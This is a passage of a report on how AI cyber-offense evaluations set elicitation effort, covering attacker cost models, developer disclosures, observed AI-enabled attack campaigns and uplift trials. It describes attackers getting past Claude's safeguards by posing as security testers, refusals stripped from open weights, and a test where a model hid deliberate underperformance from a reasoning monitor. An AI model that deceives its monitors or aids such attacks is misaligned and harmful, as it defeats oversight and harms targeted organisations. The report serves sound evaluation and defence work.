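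In a separate comparison of open and closed models, AISI used the 2.5-million-token limit on 70 tasks across all difficulty levels. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. A developer might use that four-month lag to estimate how soon attackers will have similar abilities without safeguards. But models differ in how much they gain from longer runs, so the lag could be longer or shorter at 50 million tokens.

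### Google DeepMind's analysis of attackers' costs

Google DeepMind has gone further than the other evaluators in starting from the attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger is that AI could make the stages of an attack that now need rare skills or a lot of time much easier or faster. The team studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyber attacks, and identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then used incident data and interviews with experts to find the stages that hold attackers back.

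Evaluators following this method would test a model on those stages, measure how much time, skill and money it saves attackers, and combine those savings into a score. Rodriguez and colleagues tried Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the AI models of the time would mostly help attackers work faster and hit more targets, and wouldn't give them radically new abilities.

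This method uses attackers to choose the tasks, but none of its four stages determines how much effort to put into eliciting the model's ability on them. The same cost reasoning could be used to decide this, because the attacker also has to pay for elicitation. Suppose an attack stage costs $60,000 when specialists do it by hand. With a public scaffold, each model run costs $1,000 and succeeds 10% of the time, so the expected cost is $10,000 per target. If an attacker spends $25,000 improving the scaffold and raises the success rate to 50%, the expected running cost falls to $2,000 per target.

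For a single target, the public scaffold costs $10,000 and the improved one costs $27,000. The improved scaffold is cheaper for four or more targets, with a total cost for four of $33,000 compared with $40,000. An evaluator matching a group that attacks hundreds of companies should therefore invest in the improved scaffold, while one matching an attacker with a single victim might not need to. This assumes that the attacker can keep retrying and that nobody has published a scaffold as good as the improved one.

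The result from Gemini 2.0 Flash is now mainly of historical interest, since Astra succeeds at much harder tasks, but the method may still be useful. An evaluator could apply it to Astra by asking how much a browser attack used to cost, and how much of that cost remains when a model can do the work in 41 hours.

### Beam and the limits of a test on an open model

Beam is Reflection's first open model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) has a section on cyber attacks, and Irregular independently evaluated the model's cyber abilities before its release. A score from an ordinary public scaffold would be a fair estimate of what a novice could get from Beam on the day of its release, but it would be less reliable once others had improved the model or its tools.

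Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because they can remove the refusals with a published tool. An evaluator who leaves the refusals in place would measure only what an attacker could do without such a tool.

Further training might make Beam better at hacking, since its general abilities were still rising when Reflection stopped the final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage used 10,500 processors for four weeks. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, repeating it would cost about $21 million, twice the budget of a state-sponsored group at RAND's fourth level, but training on hacking alone could cost far less. The small gain from OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much attackers could improve Beam's hacking.

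### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers' disclosures, checking each for the elicitation methods set out in Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice. Three developers had disclosed some of these methods, and the institute marked the other five "Not Mentioned".

| Developer and model | Attempts and token limits | Scaffold and tools | Version trained not to refuse |
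|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests | Resets and automatic summaries on CyberGym; code editor and command line | In tests on weapons of mass destruction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | "Where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests | Scaffold with step-by-step reasoning and reflection; tools | None listed |
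| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None listed | None listed | None listed |

A blank entry means that the institute found no mention of elicitation, though the developer may still have done some. The table also covers several kinds of risk, so an entry can make a developer's hacking tests look more thorough than they were. For Sonnet 4.5, for example, the institute found that Anthropic had studied failures and improved its prompts in tests on weapons of mass destruction, not hacking. None of the three developers clearly reported fine-tuning a model on hacking tasks. The institute also noted that OpenAI hadn't said which methods it used in which tests.

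OpenAI has since become more specific, but only about the expert-led tests of Astra. It gave the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the maximum number of subagents, the hours and the limits on human help, which is enough for someone to roughly reproduce the set-up. For its tests in general, it still says only that it used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant".

Outsiders have begun to provide information about some of the models whose developers disclosed nothing. AISI has tested newer models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, and its comparison gives both the number of attempts and the token limit. These figures help readers compare the models, but they don't show what Z.ai or DeepSeek knew when they released the weights. AISI could test an open model without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's cooperation to turn off a closed model's safeguards.

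Disclosing the token limit is easy and carries little risk. Developers have a better reason to withhold a specialised scaffold, because publishing it would help attackers. But they, Irregular and AISI could still report how many weeks their scaffolds took to build and how much the scaffolds raised scores. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether a criminal group with the same model would need a weekend or six months to match the published result.

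### Whether an attacker determined the effort

The table compares the three assessments with the most detail on recent models. "No information" means the published assessment doesn't settle the question, so the evaluators may have done the work without reporting it.

| Question | OpenAI on Astra | Irregular on Astra | AISI on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Both well-resourced and smaller groups | Low-skilled users, on one of three benchmarks | None specified; has access to the network |
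| Attempts | Five or four on benchmarks; no number for expert-led tests | No information | Ten on the range, five on each puzzle |
| Token budget | No total | No information | 100 million on the range; 2.5 or 50 million on puzzles |
| Scaffold | Codex in expert-led tests | No information | No information |
| Safeguards | Reduced for some benchmarks; otherwise unclear | No information | No information |
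| Fine-tuning for hacking | None mentioned | No information | No information |
| Expert time | Supervision only; no hours of staff work | No information | No information |
| Use of the result | Critical rating, safeguards and limits on access | Evidence for OpenAI | Public advice on security |

None of these evaluators said they had chosen a token budget or number of attempts to match a particular attacker's resources. OpenAI banned expert help because it wanted to measure what Astra could do alone, and it used Codex because that was its standard tool. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable between years. Practical reasons like these can be good ones, but the resulting scores don't correspond to any attacker tier.

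AISI came closest to matching an attacker in another test, described by OpenAI, in which it gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access to make the conditions more like those of a human attacker. In the same test, AISI disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) to measure the model's underlying ability. The test therefore matched the attacker on internet access but removed safeguards to draw out maximum ability.

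Effort affected the results of some of these tests. Mythos Preview wouldn't have completed The Last Ones with a limit of 10 million tokens. Astra would have failed on the browser with a limit of 24 hours, although it would still have broken into the kernel. Irregular's results alone would hardly have supported a Critical rating based on attacks against many hardened systems.

OpenAI would probably have strengthened Astra's safeguards anyway. It began doing so in August, when it had only a few days of tests and couldn't rule out the Critical level. A developer that acts on uncertain evidence depends less on getting the elicitation right. More effort couldn't have raised the rating either, because Critical is the highest level in the framework. It might have added detail to the assessment, such as how much a state's specialists could add by steering the model.

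Under-elicitation is more likely to change the decision for a model that scores just below a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 22 challenges in a test where Astra solved ten, and OpenAI has never rated it Critical. But the Astra system card contains no result for Sol on the browser or the kernel with 64 subagents and 41 hours. Sol might well have failed, given how much worse than Astra it did elsewhere. If it had succeeded, OpenAI would have had reason to apply its strictest safeguards one model earlier.

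A low score from Astra's successors may also be harder to trust because the model could be holding back undetected. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that held back in secret. This doesn't cast doubt on the Critical rating, since holding back could only have lowered Astra's scores. It would matter for a future model that scored below the threshold, because evaluators could spend more on tokens and scaffolds and still not learn what the model can do.

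## What real attackers have been seen to invest

Evaluators who want to match an attacker's effort need to know what attackers invest in using AI models. The best evidence comes from misuse that AI developers and security companies have caught. These companies rarely learn an attacker's budget, but they can often tell which tools the attacker had, how many people took part and how much of the work the model did.

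### A state-linked campaign built on ordinary tools

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. If a handful means five, its success rate was about one in six, against live networks that could raise an alarm.

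The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software that security testers already use. Its own contribution was mainly the scaffold, which connected those tools to Claude, divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of the model, and tracked progress over days. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic doesn't mention any fine-tuning.

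Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The operators chose the targets and approved each major step, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Review therefore took at most about 14% of the total time (ten minutes after a one-hour run).

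These estimates seem to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building the scaffold was the hardest part and needed the most human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic hasn't published how long this took, which is what an evaluator trying to match GTG-1002 would most need to know. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI, the same number RAND assumes for its third level.

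People also had to check Claude's output, because it sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. A real attack has no flag to confirm success, as a capture-the-flag exercise does, so GTG-1002 needed staff who could tell real results from invented ones. A novice with the same scaffold might have wasted much more time on false leads.

Critics questioned how much the AI had added. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published nothing others could use to check its account or detect the attackers. Klein replied that the company had shared such details privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks the AI had sped up and how often people had to intervene. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber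 espionage attacks*, reports that many in the industry were also unsure what part the AI had played. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who suspected a push for favourable regulation.

Beaumont's objection makes the campaign look less novel but more relevant to elicitation, because other attackers can get off-the-shelf tools too. Easterly's questions are harder to dismiss. Without answers, the 80% to 90% figure is one company's estimate from its own logs, and an evaluator shouldn't use it to decide how much human help to allow in a test.

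GTG-1002 may also be a poor guide to what a state can invest. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group seeking secrecy would more naturally build something in-house than use a closely monitored American model. She speculated that the group wanted people to notice. A state that ran its own model would leave no record at Anthropic, and might have put in far more effort.

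### Criminals with little money and a lot of automation

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the 2026 case that took the least effort. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter and used them to steal thousands of other parties' login details. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours with a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for AI agents. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* describes those instructions as preconfigured, so the six hours may not include the time spent writing them.

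Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense. They used public attack software and wrote their own, had AI agents manage other agents, and compared findings from different models. They got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

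Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, invested more in infrastructure. One used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and, in about 34 hours, took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all the work in that theft.

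| Attacker | People | Investment in AI | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour credential thief | One suspected attacker | A prompt and agent instructions | Coding chatbot |
| Hacktivist | One | Public attack software, plus custom tools and agents | Stolen keys for a month |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Several, loosely connected | Each affiliate's own tools and automated workflows | Accounts, plus a victim's key for about three weeks |
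| GTG-1002 | Unknown | Custom scaffold around open-source tools | Accounts, through false claims about their purpose |

The hacktivist had a multi-agent scaffold and could run it for weeks without paying for tokens. They also had some programming ability, though Anthropic can't say exactly how much of the skill was theirs and how much was Claude's. An evaluator could easily have misclassified them. By headcount and money they were a low-tier attacker, so an evaluator might have represented them with a chatbot and a few prompts.

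Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they aren't typical of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing for an attack, and 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, which is much of what a cyber range tests. So most attackers in the sample drew far less out of Claude than an evaluator would.

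But 80% of them used Claude Code, so an evaluator who wants to represent an ordinary attacker should start with an agent that can run commands and treat a plain chatbot as the exception. Attackers' technical skill was also a weak guide to risk. Guru and colleagues scored each account on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm, and skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The score measures how much Anthropic thinks a case should worry defenders, not whether the attack worked, so it doesn't show that novices succeed as often as experts.

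### Stolen access and token budgets

Theft makes it harder to estimate an attacker's token budget from their wealth. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, which covers a November 2026 report by Google, describes criminals who hijacked companies' cloud accounts and ran up more than $100,000 in charges in one day. The worst cases reached $1 million in total. At AISI's average of $10 for a long run, $100,000 would pay for 10,000 runs. One attacker probably didn't use all of the stolen access, because thieves also resell it.

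Resold access isn't always cheap. Google found prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets, so a run of 50 million tokens would cost between $5 and $1,250. Buyers also may not get the model they paid for. Anthropic found a group that advertised discounted Claude access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their account details.

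Help Net Security reports that Google still considers the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers. This is compatible with the low cost of AISI's runs, because an attacker who scans thousands of targets around the clock needs far more tokens than one who tries a single puzzle, and also has to replace each account that a developer bans.

A stolen key also doesn't switch off a model's refusals. Some sellers offer models with their safeguards disabled, but the strongest closed models may be hard to get this way. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, including attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and all of them failed. An evaluator trying to match a criminal may therefore get a more realistic test by limiting the version of the model than by limiting the number of tokens.

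### How fast attack scaffolds spread

If a novice can soon use an expert's scaffold, an evaluator can't rely for long on the novice's inability to build one. The 2026 cases give some idea of how long this takes. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 using its custom scaffold in September 2025, and six to eight months later, in spring 2026, the hacktivist was using similar software that was publicly available. Anthropic says such tools, including PentAGI, reproduce much of GTG-1002's scaffold for anyone who downloads them.

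This interval is only a rough measure, because GTG-1002 may have had its scaffold long before September, and the public tools may have been available before anyone saw the hacktivist use them. It also doesn't show that GTG-1002's code leaked. Security testers build and publish similar tools for legitimate work, so a novice can get a capable scaffold even if every state agency keeps its scaffold secret.

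State-linked groups use the same public tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a suspected Chinese-linked attacker using two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google also found attackers experimenting with a free add-on for Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 examples of past software flaws. It expects these examples to steer a model towards flaws it might otherwise miss. If Google is right, attackers can get part of the benefit of specialised training without having the model's weights.

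Criminals have used a public tool called ARTEX since at least August 2026, according to an FBI alert from 13 November. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. An evaluator who waited for public reports before adding a tool to the novice's kit would have left ARTEX out for at least two and a half months while criminals were using it.

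Attackers also sell what they make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that underground sellers were offering AI attack tools by the end of 2025. Some sellers claimed to have their own models but used commercial ones. Their customers get a wrapper around a model that an evaluator can test, and may still run into the developer's safeguards.

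These dates suggest that an assumption about a novice's tools can become outdated in the six months between Microsoft's tests. Other limits may last longer. Google's researchers found that the public tools were fast but left obvious traces, which makes them less useful to anyone who needs to stay hidden. But a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected.

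Anthropic goes too far when it concludes that criminal groups now differ from states more in intent than in sophistication. In its cases, small groups attacked many targets at once, but this isn't evidence that a novice could run the Russian group's operation. Even with the best public scaffold, a novice would probably be worse than that group at choosing targets, checking results and avoiding detection.

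### How much AI helps people of different skill

Threat reports don't show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Randomised trials can estimate this by giving some people a model and withholding it from others. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift.

At AISI's request, RAND ran such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security. RAND gave them challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half could use AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

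The uplift in completing whole attacks was generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

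AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation or both, which got them started but didn't help equally with every later step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests.

The trial was probably too small to rule out a substantial benefit for novices. If it had 39 novices with AI and 39 without, and 30% of those without AI completed the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval around an 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. That range includes both no effect and more than a doubling of the novices' success rate.

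The result was also soon outdated. Participants had used AI as a chatbot for up to eight hours. After Claude Code solved the same capture-the-flag challenges in 2026, RAND concluded that anyone able to install it could now complete them. RAND's researchers ran that test themselves, so it shows what a novice could do with the tool but doesn't measure how many novices would manage it. Still, installing an agent takes far less skill than building a scaffold.

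A competition called NeuroGrid compared teams using AI agents with human-only teams on 36 hacking challenges over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the 120 AI teams completed significantly more challenges than the 958 human-only teams. People on the AI teams could still direct their agents. Participants were not randomly assigned, so the AI teams may have done better because their members were more skilled or motivated. The organiser, Hack The Box, has a commercial interest in the results, which it presented in a paper titled *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*.

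Better trials will need to be repeated as new models come out. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies and describes emerging solutions, such as standard sets of tasks and test software with recorded versions. These could make a trial easier to repeat after a major model release. A trial that varied the scaffold as well as AI access would be particularly useful, because it could measure how much of an expert's elicitation work a novice can use.

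### Whether attackers adopt what works

Even a tool that gives a large uplift does no harm if attackers don't use it, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluators to study adoption as well as capability. They point to research on images altered to fool AI systems. The paper that launched the field had more than 18,000 citations, yet they found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods it inspired to do harm. Attackers preferred simpler tricks, such as wearing a mask.

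Lukošiūtė and Swanda also suggest that better writing might not increase phishing, because some scammers may make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark that rewards fluent emails would then measure something those criminals don't want. One group that tracks phishing saw a sudden fall after a free domain-name service closed, which suggests that cheap web addresses had mattered more than good prose.

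Their observation that few attackers had adopted AI is now out of date. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is an expert's assumption, not a count, and it includes uses as minor as translating an email. But the recent cases fit most of the motives Lukošiūtė and Swanda list. Attackers saved labour, reached more targets and needed less skill. They adopted the public scaffolds despite the traces these leave, so many seem to value speed more than secrecy.

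Attackers have mostly used the speed AI gives them on old weaknesses. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hultquist says they are still going after known, unfixed flaws. Benchmarks built around new or very difficult flaws may therefore miss what most criminals want from a model. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that small companies were relatively safe because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. If AI reduces the effort of an attack enough, small companies lose that protection even if attackers use no new techniques.

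Adoption can change the number of attacks as much as capability does. In the earlier worked example, all 1,000 criminals tried, giving 100 expected successes. If only 5% tried, the expected number would fall to 5, with no change in the model's score. Evaluators should therefore include adoption in the risk estimate, but low adoption isn't a good reason to put less effort into eliciting the model's ability. They couldn't use a weaker test to predict what will happen when more criminals start using the model.

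### Attackers who leave no record

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and each mainly sees how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Someone who plans with one model and writes code with another would look less capable to each developer than they are.

Attackers who run an open model themselves are even harder to observe. ITPro mentions a Chinese-linked group that hosted its own model on hacked cloud systems during a campaign against US medical facilities. No AI developer would have seen those prompts. An attacker could also fine-tune an open model for hacking, and the company that released it would have no record of it. The lack of fine-tuning in the cases above is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't do it.

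Investigators can sometimes infer AI use from what an attacker leaves behind. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The attack code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score, so the group was highly confident that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw. It didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini, and it couldn't say how many attempts they had made or what they had spent.

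A method missing from these reports may also appear in them soon afterward. Google wrote in its third-quarter report that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous process against real targets. In November, it described software that compared old and new versions of web applications, looked for the flaws that updates had fixed, and wrote and launched attacks without human help. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the software used several models, including some that ran locally. An evaluator who had ruled out such automation because nobody had reported it would have needed to revise that assumption within months.

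Past cases can still set a minimum for testing effort, since a test with a weaker scaffold than the hacktivist's would underestimate at least one lone attacker. But attackers may spend more when they expect a larger return, so these cases can't set a maximum. The Russian-speaking criminal who sought an unreleased Claude model had earlier tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. A single payment of that size would cover the $1 million budget of a group at RAND's third level.
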